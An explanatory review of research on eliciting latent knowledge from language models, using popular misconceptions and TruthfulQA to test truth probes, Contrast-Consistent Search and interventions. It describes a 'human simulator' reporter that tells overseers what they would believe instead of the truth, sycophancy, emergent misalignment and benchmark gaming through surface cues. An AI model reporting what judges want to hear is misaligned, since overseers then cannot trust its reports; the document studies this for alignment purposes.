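# Popular human misconceptions as a test for eliciting knowledge that no human can verify

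## What is the test, and what is it a stand-in for?

A popular misconception is a false claim that many people believe although reliable sources contradict it, such as the claim that people use only about 10% of their brains. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a collection of questions that invite such errors, includes one about this myth, and its guide for human evaluators classes the answer "I think it's around 10%" as a "qualified lie". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text that people wrote, which contains both many repetitions of the brain myth and its refutation. A model may therefore repeat the myth even though it has learned the information needed to reject it.

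Researchers who try to recover such information can check their results because experts know the answers. They ultimately want to recover superhuman knowledge, meaning knowledge that no available human labeler can verify, from future models that may have it. They therefore use misconceptions as a proxy test, treating results on questions they can score as evidence about questions they can't.

### How a model comes to repeat what it could reject

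A developer trains a language model to predict the next word in passages of text, adjusting its weights so that the word the author wrote gets a higher probability. The procedure is the same whether or not the passage is true. Suppose that 70% of the passages about how much of their brains people use repeat the myth that it is only 10%, and the other 30% correct it. With no other clues, a model minimizes its prediction error by giving the myth a probability of 0.7, and a user who takes the most likely answer gets the myth. This is an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because such answers are common in its training text.

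The 30 corrections shape the weights as well. To predict both a neurology textbook and a self-help book, the model has to store both answers and some way of telling which answer fits which kind of text. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) blamed such errors on a mismatch between the training objective and the truth, not on a lack of ability. They doubted that larger models alone would fix this mismatch. They also pointed out that training on human ratings can lead to the same errors. Many developers later train a model on human ratings of its answers, and a rater who cannot judge an answer may reward a false one. For example, a rater who believes the brain myth will mark it as correct.

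### Latent knowledge, and two ways to report it

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally but may not report in its answers. Researchers define "holds" in more than one way. Burns and colleagues look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes a sentence. They define the activations as containing the answer if a small classifier trained on them with the correct labels could reach high accuracy. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, instead look at the model's output and count how often the correct answer is among its most probable candidates, even when the model gives a different one. Neither definition requires a model to have beliefs in the way a person does.

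Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including where people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) named the problem in a 2021 report and called it central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In the report's thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond. One part predicts what the security camera will show. Another, the reporter, answers questions about what has happened. People train the reporter on simple scenes where they can tell for themselves whether the diamond is safe.

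Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A direct translator reports what the model represents as true. A human simulator works out what a human judge would conclude from the video and reports that. (ARC's *ELK prize results* also uses both terms in discussing proposed solutions and their counterexamples.) If a thief tampers with the camera so that the video looks normal, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is fine. On the brain question, a human simulator that models a typical member of the public answers 10%. One that models a neurologist gives the right answer, and on that question nobody could tell it from a direct translator.

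### Probes, labels and scores

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a number between 0 and 1. This number is treated as the probability that a statement is true. To find the weights, researchers ordinarily need ground-truth labels, the answers they treat as correct when they train, select or score a method.

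A label-free method looks for truth through some other property. Contrast-Consistent Search, the method that Burns and colleagues introduced, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It takes each yes-no question, such as whether people use only 10% of their brains, and completes it once with "Yes" and once with "No". It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply read off which word came last. Finally it searches for weights that minimize, over all questions, the loss

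L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions. The first term penalizes pairs that do not add up to 1. The second penalizes fence-sitting. A probe that gives 0.5 to both versions has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" has a loss of only 0.01.

But a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" also has a loss of 0.01. The loss rewards consistent, confident answers, and is the same whichever end of the scale means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one. They described a way that could in principle make this choice without labels, but the reported scores used labels for it.

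Researchers can score a probe by its accuracy or by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2, it ranks three of the four true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Researchers don't have to choose a cut-off between "true" and "false" to calculate AUROC, but they still need to know which statements are true.

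### The evaluation dilemma

That last requirement is a problem for methods meant to recover superhuman knowledge. No one can write an answer key for such knowledge, because if they could, it would not be superhuman. Any experiment that has an answer key therefore tests these methods on something else.

Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained the thinking behind Contrast-Consistent Search in 2022. He worried that much theoretical work on alignment was ungrounded or intractable, and that much experimental work would not carry over to models beyond human level. Human feedback is more or less sufficient for a model that knows no more than its raters, but is likely to fail for one that knows far more. So if an experiment succeeds on today's models, we need some further reason to think the result will hold for future ones.

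The reason Burns offered was the absence of human labels. A method that leans on human judgment meets a barrier at the point where human judgment gives out. For a method that never consults people, he argued, there need be no fundamental difference between a question at human level and one above it, and success on the first may therefore be meaningful evidence about the second. He hedged this in two ways. A pretrained model's outputs are themselves predictions of what people would write, so a method that relies on those outputs is label-free only in a weak sense. And current models might represent little more than what a human would call true, while later ones might also represent what they themselves take to be true, which would make today's experiments a poor guide. (He also offered hypotheses about how one might tell the two apart in a superhuman model.)

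Burns said his paper did not show that the method could separate what a model believes from what a human would say, or that it could recover superhuman knowledge. On recovering superhuman knowledge, he wrote that the field was "bottlenecked on good evaluation setups for this right now".

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that label-free methods are most useful where ground-truth labels are missing. It still scores every method on held-out questions with known answers, and acknowledges that real tasks beyond human ability would have no such answers. The paper warns that if an operator used a label-free method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways no human would notice, the operator would not find out that the method was inadequate until the damage was done. *Evaluating Superhuman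 Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) addresses the same difficulty by looking for contradictions among a model's judgments, which can expose a mistake without an answer key but cannot confirm that an answer is right.

### The argument for the proxy

Popular misconceptions seem to offer a way around the dilemma because most people believe them, but experts know the right answers. The majority stands in for all of humanity at a future time when models know more than anyone, and the experts provide the answer key.

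1. Many people would label these questions wrongly.
2. The model knows better, whatever it answers.
3. The method recovers the correct answers without relying on correct labels.
4. So the method should also recover truths that nobody can label.

Researchers can check each of the first three steps empirically for a given set of questions, model and method. Step 1 depends on who the labelers are. For the brain question, it holds if they come from the general public and fails if they are neurologists.

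Step 2 is hard to establish. Tao and colleagues found that models often give a wrong or "unsure" answer while the correct one is among their high-probability candidates, which is recent evidence that stated answers understate what models hold. But their result concerns factual question answering in general. A model trained on both the brain myth and its correction would rank both highly, and this alone would not show that it represents one of them as true. The reasoning may also be circular. If researchers rely on a probe to establish that the model has the correct knowledge, they cannot then count the probe's success as a separate finding, and if the probe fails, they may not know whether the method failed or the model lacked the knowledge.

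The early evidence for step 3 came from ordinary questions. Burns and colleagues tested Contrast-Consistent Search on ten datasets and reported an average accuracy of 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. The averages leave out one of their six models because it had trained on most of the datasets. In a further experiment, closer to the case of a misconception, they put wrongly answered questions before each new question, so that a model that imitates its context would also answer wrongly. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that the probe can stay accurate when a model's answers get worse comes largely from one model. A misleading prompt is also a more superficial cause of error than a falsehood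 repeated throughout the training text.

Step 4 is an extrapolation. No experiment on misconceptions can test it, because some person knows the answer to every question in such an experiment. Any support for it must come from a reason to think that the method works the same way on questions no person can answer, and Burns's point about the absence of human labels is one such reason. The method might instead recover what well-informed people say. In that case it would get the brain question right and pass steps 1 to 3 in full, but it would have nothing to recover on a question about which no person is well informed.

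### Who has used misconceptions in this way

The four steps are a reconstruction, and the closest works each supply only part of the argument. The idea of having experts score what other people cannot is older than the label-free methods. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) built its experiment on "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current general AI systems fail. The specialists then judge whether a technique helps the non-specialists get good answers out of a model. Misconceptions provide the same two groups of people, but a label-free method does not involve the non-specialists, and the model is supposed to have the answer already.

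Burns and colleagues mention common misconceptions early in their paper as an example of what a model can learn by imitation, but they did not test on them. Their ten datasets cover sentiment, news topics, logical inference, story endings, reading questions and everyday physical reasoning, and people rarely hold firm false beliefs about questions such as how a short story ends. A reader who responded to Burns's explanation proposed something closer to the misconception test. They suggested running the probe on questions such as what happens when you break a mirror, for which a small model might answer that the glass shatters and a large one might answer with seven years of bad luck. The probe could then show whether the larger model represented the truth better internally as well as being a better mimic.

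Wen, Ankner, Burns and colleagues (2025) used misconceptions to test a label-free method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their algorithm searches for true-false labels that a model can easily predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. On TruthfulQA, which they describe as a test of "common misconceptions", it matched the accuracy of training on the correct labels. For evidence about superhuman knowledge, they used a separate task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five human annotators averaged 60% on it, while the label-free method reached 80%, again level with training on correct labels. This task also had an answer key, because the bloggers had stated their gender, so the model beat the annotators at guessing something that other people knew.

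Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues directly question the inference itself in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). They reran the comparison of Wen and colleagues on the same datasets, including TruthfulQA, and found that much simpler methods closed most of the gap to training on correct labels. They concluded that closing this gap is "not a very high bar", and saw no strong reason to expect such techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful models. They suggested that the techniques might fail, for example, in a real application where some consistent and salient human belief is wrong. Salience is how strongly a feature stands out in a model's activations or predictions compared with others, and a belief that nearly everyone shares may well stand out more than the truth does.

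That seems to describe a popular misconception, and TruthfulQA was already among their datasets. They apparently did not think good results on it were enough, and called for harder datasets that capture the salience of incorrect human beliefs. The follow-up study by Canavan and colleagues lists human beliefs first among the features that might be more salient than truth, but it tests the problem with other features, such as political leaning and a character's stated agreement, and includes no set of misconceptions.

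*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, also collected misconceptions, to study how models respond to a user who is mistaken. It took about 75 misconceptions and conspiracy theories from TruthfulQA and about 50 from a podcast, and used them as examples from which GPT-4 generated more. One of the researchers verified the new items using web search and GPT-4, and the final list grades the items by difficulty. The list could also serve as raw material for a test of latent knowledge.

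## What counts as a popular misconception, and do models still repeat them?

Misconceptions can serve as a proxy for questions that human judges can't answer only if many people would label them wrongly. An answer key can't establish this. For example, the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid is false, but hardly anyone believes it, so it would be useless as a proxy. Each item therefore needs a measure of how many people believe the claim, as well as a check that it is false.

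### Measuring belief as well as falsity

Psychologists have tried to make both measurements for decades, because they want to know which myths about the mind their students bring to class. Bensley and Lilienfeld (2015), in *What Is a Psychological Misconception?*, count a claim as false if the research consensus contradicts it. They judge this from reviews, mainly those in a 2010 book Lilienfeld co-wrote on 50 popular myths. They need surveys to find out who believes the claim, and they argue that many earlier surveys measured this badly.

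Researchers commonly called a claim a misconception if at least 50% of respondents chose the wrong option. On a true-false test, people who guess are also wrong about half the time, so a claim that nobody knows anything about can meet this threshold without being a widespread myth. Ambiguous wording also makes people endorse more myths. When students in a 1986 study could answer "don't know/no opinion", they did so 12.2% of the time, and discarding those answers lowered the frequency of misconceptions by 8% on 14 of the items.

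In Bensley and Lilienfeld's own test, students see each myth beside the correct claim, choose which is "most true", and rate how certain they are. Bensley and Lilienfeld count a claim as a misconception only if significantly more than half of the students choose it in each of two samples, of 162 and 173. In the smaller sample, that requires about 94 students, or 58%, at the usual 5% significance level. The certainty ratings would be useful for the proxy too, because they help separate guesses from firm beliefs. Errors from guessing go in both directions and tend to cancel out when a researcher pools many labels, but pooling doesn't remove the error shared by people who are sure of a myth.

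Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, measured belief in claims that AI researchers also use. They picked 50 questions from TruthfulQA that they expected to divide opinion and reworded them as yes-no questions, such as whether eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. Then 151 participants rated their belief in each on a five-point scale, while the factual status of each claim came from TruthfulQA's answers. The researchers summarized the ratings of each question as

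S = [0.8(n₅ − n₁) + 0.2(n₄,₅ − n₁,₂)] / N

where N is the number of responses, n₅ and n₁ count the ratings at the two ends of the scale, and n₄,₅ and n₁,₂ count the two highest and the two lowest ratings. S is close to 0 when the two camps balance, and close to 1 or −1 when nearly everyone is firmly on the same side.

The deception study kept the 30 questions with the most divided beliefs because it needed both believers and disbelievers to write arguments for the same claim. The proxy can use the same kind of survey, but it needs false claims that a clear majority accepts, because about half of the labelers are already right when opinion is evenly divided.

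### The construction of TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Its creators wrote all the questions and gave each one a source and a set of true and false reference answers. In this benchmark, a claim counts as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even if astrologers believe it.

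An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" and "I don't know" count as truthful even when the model could have given the correct answer. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100% for truthfulness. The evaluators therefore also judge whether an answer is informative, meaning it reduces the uncertainty the question raised.

The creators began with questions that they thought some people would answer falsely. They tested these on GPT-3-175B, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and removed any that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 questions, which they did not test. More than half of the benchmark therefore consists of questions that GPT-3-175B tended to get wrong, which can bias later experiments as well as that model's own score. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3-175B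 had an average truth score of 0.209 on all the questions and 0.284 on the untested ones.

TruthfulQA had one person answer 250 of its questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, and 94% of the answers were true. This shows what a careful person can look up, but not how many people believe each myth, which TruthfulQA didn't survey. Some of the questions also don't seem to be about popular misconceptions. One is about a reasonable defense against a suspected vampire, and another is about whether the model is conscious. For the first step of the argument to hold, a researcher has to select questions from TruthfulQA and then ask people what they believe.

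### The results of 2021

The best model in the original evaluation, GPT-3-175B with a "helpful" prompt, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. The prompt told it to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With the default prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 were less truthful. A "harmful" prompt, with sample answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist, made the largest version even less truthful.

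| GPT-3 version and prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights, default | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion, default | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion, default | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion, default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion, harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The creators had expected this decline, which they called inverse scaling, because a model that predicts its training text better should also produce more imitative falsehoods. To check whether the form of the questions was tripping up large models, they changed one to three words in each question, so that "Where did fortune cookies originate?" became a question about chocolate chip cookies. Larger models did better on these control questions. The decline also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of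 models that was not used to select the questions. Its share of true answers fell from 43.6% in the smallest version to 26.8% in the largest.

The last column of the table makes the result less dramatic. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14.2% for the smallest GPT-3 to 18.2% for the largest, while answers that were true but uninformative fell from about 23% to about 2%. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

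The helpful prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers but raised the share that were both true and informative by only about three percentage points, so most of the gain came from uninformative answers. The gain is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-3 already knew the right answers.

### Scores since then

Inverse scaling didn't last. Within about a year, truthfulness was rising again with size among the largest versions of newer models. These models included InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, and Gopher, whose developers filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality sources.

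*Who believes more myths about humans*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, tested early ChatGPT on 48 psychology myths that researchers had already tested on students. ChatGPT got 85% right, against 50% for final-year psychology students. For each of the seven myths it got wrong, at least 69% of those students had been wrong too, and 95% believed one of the seven, that students learn best when teaching matches their learning style. Imitating people would produce this pattern. Yet ChatGPT rejected the claim that men and women communicate in completely different ways, which 86% of the students believed. The post also described some of the seven "errors" as arguably correct.

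*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* describes a version of the benchmark, released by its creators in January 2025, that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer. The paper judges that the strongest model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is probably close to human performance. It also reports that larger models now seem to score higher even without any training as assistants, but says it is unclear whether this holds for answers in a model's own words.

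Scores from 2026 are harder to interpret. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top TruthfulQA score on the public leaderboard llm-stats was 66.9% in May 2026. That score belonged to Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, which has only 8 billion weights, so the leaderboard is weak evidence of how the strongest models of that year perform.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls TruthfulQA saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones, and attributes this to models being trained on its questions. Stanford AIMS's database page *TruthfulQA-MC* marks it as not saturated, but that rating covers 150 models from an older leaderboard, so the two judgments are compatible. The questions have been public since 2021, and a model trained on them and their answers may do well without having worked out which of two competing claims in its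 training text is true.

Some of the answer key is also wrong or disputable. In 2021 an outside checker disagreed with 7 of 100 sampled questions, and the creators revised 43 questions after this and other checks. Bang and colleagues examined the errors of Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, and found more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the benchmark, on which the standard multiple-choice scoring marked the model wrong although it could have been factually correct. Some of these cases came from the scoring method, which picks the reference answer whose wording the model assigns the highest probability and so can favor a false answer in a familiar tone. Others came from errors in the key. For example, it lists recreational cannabis as illegal in all Asian countries, but Thailand decriminalized the drug for a time after the benchmark came out.

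A model can also do better than chance without knowing anything about the subject. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, the University of Utah's 2026 audit, 25% of the true answers in the two-option version open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six such features, including length and hedging, and it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy (AUROC 0.715) without seeing the questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden.

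None of this proves that language models take these shortcuts. The creators point out that nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the original five or so, whereas a model that exploited the extra options should have scored lower. But guessing is also easier with two options, so the comparison is weak evidence. Namjoo and colleagues offer a subset of 476 question pairs on which their classifier does little better than chance. This subset addresses the surface cues, but a model may have memorized these questions too.

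### Base models and assistants

A base model has been trained to predict the next word but has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that base models score substantially below chat models that do equally well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, and attributes the gap to a "truthful orientation" that the further training instills. If this is right, ordinary imitative falsehoods are most likely to survive in base models.

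The same training makes assistants harder to use as test subjects. The creators note that developers may use TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, as a target when designing an assistant. An assistant may reject the brain myth because people specifically rewarded it for doing so, in which case its correct answer is also the one its human judges wanted.

Even base models get misconceptions wrong at some points in training and right at others. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of models whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They showed each checkpoint obvious claims labeled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. Then they tested it on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day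 on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model will fail this test if it has learned from the examples to label claims by whether they sound true.

Performance rose and fell abruptly between checkpoints, while scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. The paper illustrates the size of these swings with a different task, simple arithmetic in which the sample answers form a tempting pattern. On this task, the OLMo3 model with 32 billion weights went from 81% accuracy to 0% and back to 81.7% over about 40 billion of the trillions of tokens (word pieces) it processed in training.

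A model probably doesn't forget such facts and relearn them that quickly. The researchers think that shallow and general ways of computing an answer compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one the model uses. So whether a base model fails on a misconception may depend on which checkpoint an experimenter downloads. The test doesn't show how often these models would state a myth in reply to a plain question, since their task is to continue a pattern of labels.

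### Natural and induced gaps

If an assistant already rejects the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, nobody needs a probe to extract that answer. A probe that agrees with the assistant may still detect something interesting, but it recovers nothing missing from the assistant's answer. Misconceptions work as a proxy only when the model's answers differ from its internal knowledge.

A natural gap arises when ordinary training leads a model to state a falsehood even though it knows the truth. Base models are the obvious place to look for such gaps. The remaining errors in assistants are a poor source, because a collection of questions that a good model "gets wrong" also includes questions whose answer keys are wrong. Using a natural gap also doesn't make it any easier to establish the second step of the argument, that the model knows better than it answers.

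An induced gap avoids that difficulty. The experimenter starts with a model that answers correctly, then makes it answer falsely by using a misleading prompt, a persona, a user who insists on the myth, or fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). The earlier correct answer is direct evidence that the model had the information, and the experimenter can compare the model's activations on the same question before and after the change.

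A falsehood that a model states because of a prompt has a different cause from one it states unprompted. Suppose that a prompt tells an assistant to answer as a believer in the brain myth. The model can tell from the prompt that it is playing a part, and it can represent what the character would say separately from what is true and from what most people think. A method that recovers the right answer here works on role-play, but it may not work on a false belief that the model states unprompted. The experimenter could equally have prompted the model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, which is not a belief that people hold.

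Fine-tuning leaves no such instruction in the prompt, but it can damage the knowledge that the experiment is supposed to recover. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, trained three models with about 4 to 8 billion weights to make algebra mistakes typical of students, such as expanding 3(x + 4) to 3x + 4. Models that learned a single mistake also applied it to problems where it didn't belong, and became worse at solving problems. Mixing in correct solutions prevented this, even when they made up only 25% of the examples. Without them, if a probe fails on the fine-tuned model, the probe may be faulty or the training may have damaged the knowledge.

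Models that learned ten mistakes at once could still solve problems correctly when asked to. This shows that a model can retain the truth alongside a falsehood it was trained to give, as the second step of the argument requires. But it also means that an experimenter can recover the truth by asking for it. That might not work on a model with superhuman knowledge that has learned to say what its judges believe. Its false answers would also come from its ordinary training, as they do in a natural gap.

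## Does a model represent the truth while it states the falsehood?

Researchers usually use a supervised truth probe, trained on correct labels, to find a correct answer that a model doesn't state. To find superhuman knowledge, such a probe would have to learn from ordinary facts and then work on a different kind of question. How well these probes transfer therefore matters as much as how accurate they are.

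### How a truth probe is built

Researchers start with statements labeled true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets on narrow topics, including 1,496 statements about which country a city is in, 354 Spanish-English translations and 1,980 comparisons of two numbers. They kept the statements simple and uncontroversial, like the false claim that Zagreb is in Japan, and avoided TruthfulQA because its questions are intentionally misleading. Their main results are about facts that hardly anyone disputes.

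They then ran each statement through a model and recorded its activations at one layer and one token. In LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, they used layer 13 and the statement's final period, by which point the model has processed every word. Each statement becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each activation.

The next step is to find a direction in that space that separates the true statements from the false ones. Logistic regression searches for the weights that best predict the labels. The mean-difference method, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, needs no search. It subtracts the average activations of the false statements, μ⁻, from the average activations of the true ones, μ⁺:

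θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of activations for a new statement, minus the average over the whole dataset, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for an equal number of false ones. Then θ is (2, 0) and the overall average is (2, 1). A new statement with activations (2.8, 4) becomes (0.8, 3) after the subtraction, so θ · x is 1.6 and p is about 0.83. The second activation is unusually high, but it doesn't affect p because its average was the same for true and false statements.

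Logistic regression can give a different direction from the mean difference. If another feature overlaps with truth in the activations, the regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference. This helps on the training topic, but the tilted direction may match the model's representation of truth less closely. In Marks and Tegmark's tests, the mean difference transferred slightly better on average.

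The last step is to test the probe on a new topic. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish-English translations with at least 92% accuracy. But the direction for statements about cities was almost at right angles to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe trained on cities also picks up how closely a city is associated with a country. A close association is typical of true statements like "Paris is in France", but also of false ones like "Paris is not in France". Training probes on both kinds of statement improved transfer.

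To check whether the probes were only detecting likely text, they also trained other probes on 10,000 nonfactual passages that ended with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes were generally worse at separating true statements from false ones, especially on negated statements and number comparisons. The negated statements most resemble popular myths, which are false but likely text, because the false negated statements tended to be more likely than the true ones.

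Marks and Tegmark shifted a small group of the model's internal activations along the probe's direction. The model then treated false statements in its prompt as true, and vice versa. So the direction could affect the model's output as well as predict the labels.

### Probes on TruthfulQA

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) applied supervised probes to misconceptions. They paired TruthfulQA's questions with its reference answers and ran the 5,918 pairs through LLaMA-7B. They trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate on held-out pairs. They reported a 40% gap between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers.

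They then used the probes to change the answers. As the model generated each word, they took the heads whose probes were most accurate and shifted those heads' activations toward "true". In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, this raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. They found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, which a user can adjust by changing the size of the shift.

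The 40% gap is a poor measure of how much true information the model represented but did not state. The probe only has to classify an answer someone else wrote, while the model has to produce one. TruthfulQA averages 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a classifier that always chose "false" would be right about 56% of the time. Some of the probe's 83.3% accuracy may also come from surface cues like those Namjoo and colleagues found in the benchmark's answers.

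The intervention is better evidence because it changed what the model wrote, but it doesn't settle what the direction represents. On a benchmark where the tempting answer is usually a myth, the model could also score higher by giving more cautious or contradicting replies.

### Historical beliefs under a persona

Assistants now reject many of the myths in TruthfulQA, so more recent work often induces a gap between what a model says and what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play people from the past and measured whether the role changed the models' internal representation of truth as well as their answers.

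The experiment used 15 personas, of which ten were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each persona had 120 statements in each of several categories. "Era-believed" statements are false but would have seemed true to the persona, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. "Era-false" statements cover matching topics but are false claims that the persona would have rejected. A probe that tracks only truth should score the two categories alike, whatever role the model is playing. A language model wrote the statements and a later version of it audited them, so the categories are based on the models' judgment of what people believed, not on a survey.

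The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and the replications used the smaller Qwen 3 8B. Sturgeon and colleagues trained logistic probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data. To compare models, they rescaled the probe scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

The researchers induced the personas in several ways. They used a system prompt that described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge. They also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. A longer procedure, Open Character Training, started from a written account of the character's worldview. It trained the model first to prefer answers that fit this account, then on self-descriptions written as the character. For comparison, the researchers also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set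 of bad examples, here mostly bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

To test how firmly a model held to a false claim, researchers wrote the claim into the model's side of a conversation and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model judged whether the first model defended the claim.

| Training | Shift toward "true", Llama | Shift toward "true", Qwen | Defended, Llama | Defended, Qwen |
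|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14.2% | 17.3% |
| Open Character Training | +0.20 | +0.09 | 62.3% | 41.6% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% | 43% |

The rows measure slightly different things. The shift for fine-tuning is the change in the score of era-believed statements, while the shift for character training is the rise in that score relative to era-false statements. The shifts for emergent misalignment come from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, and its defense rates cover 13 kinds of claim. The researchers didn't report a matching pair of figures for prompting, but the defense rate rose with the depth of the method, so it was lower for prompting than for fine-tuning. On Qwen, prompting raised the score of era-believed statements relative to era-false ones by only about 0.03.

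Prompting and fine-tuning had little effect on the probe's scores, even though the models took on the roles. When asked about its identity, Llama answered as the persona 100% of the time with a system prompt and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning. Yet after fine-tuning, era-believed falsehoods averaged 0.43 on the truth scale, and true statements that the persona would also have accepted averaged 0.86. Llama defended 64.9% of those truths, 14.2% of the era-believed falsehoods and 0.5% of the era-false ones. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character.

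This supports the second step of the argument for induced gaps, since the model can speak as someone who holds a false belief while its activations still represent that belief as closer to false. The behavioral evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers wrote the model's claims for it and challenged them by appealing to experts. A model that usually defers to experts would back down regardless of what it represented as true.

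On Llama, character training also lowered the probe's scores for modern truths that the persona's era rejected, and the trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Inducing a misconception this way may change the representation that a probe is supposed to recover.

Emergent misalignment changed the representation most. The researchers retrained the probe on each altered model and compared its direction with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.58 for the misaligned Llama model and about 0.97 after persona fine-tuning. The shift toward "true" was even larger with the original probe, so retraining the probe didn't cause it. Misalignment still produced a larger shift than persona fine-tuning when both used 7,049 examples (0.44 versus 0.17 for Llama).

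The misaligned models' high defense rate is harder to interpret, because they defended claims in every category, including plain factual errors whose probe scores had barely changed. The researchers call this a general rigidity. A model can therefore defend a falsehood even when the probe scores it as no truer than before.

### Why a persona favors the beliefs of its era

Without a persona, the probe gave era-believed and era-false statements nearly the same scores. When a model took on a persona, the scores of both fell, as did those of simple truths that hold in any era, but the scores of era-believed statements fell least. On Llama, era-believed statements then scored higher than era-false ones by 0.86 with a system prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning. These differences are in the probe's raw units, so they can't be compared with the shifts in the table, and they don't mean that the probe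 classified the era-believed statements as true.

One explanation is that the probe's score depends partly on how well a statement fits its context. In a conversation with a Victorian naturalist, a claim about the aether is more likely to appear than a falsehood the naturalist would have rejected. The role could then lower every score but have a smaller effect on claims that fit the context.

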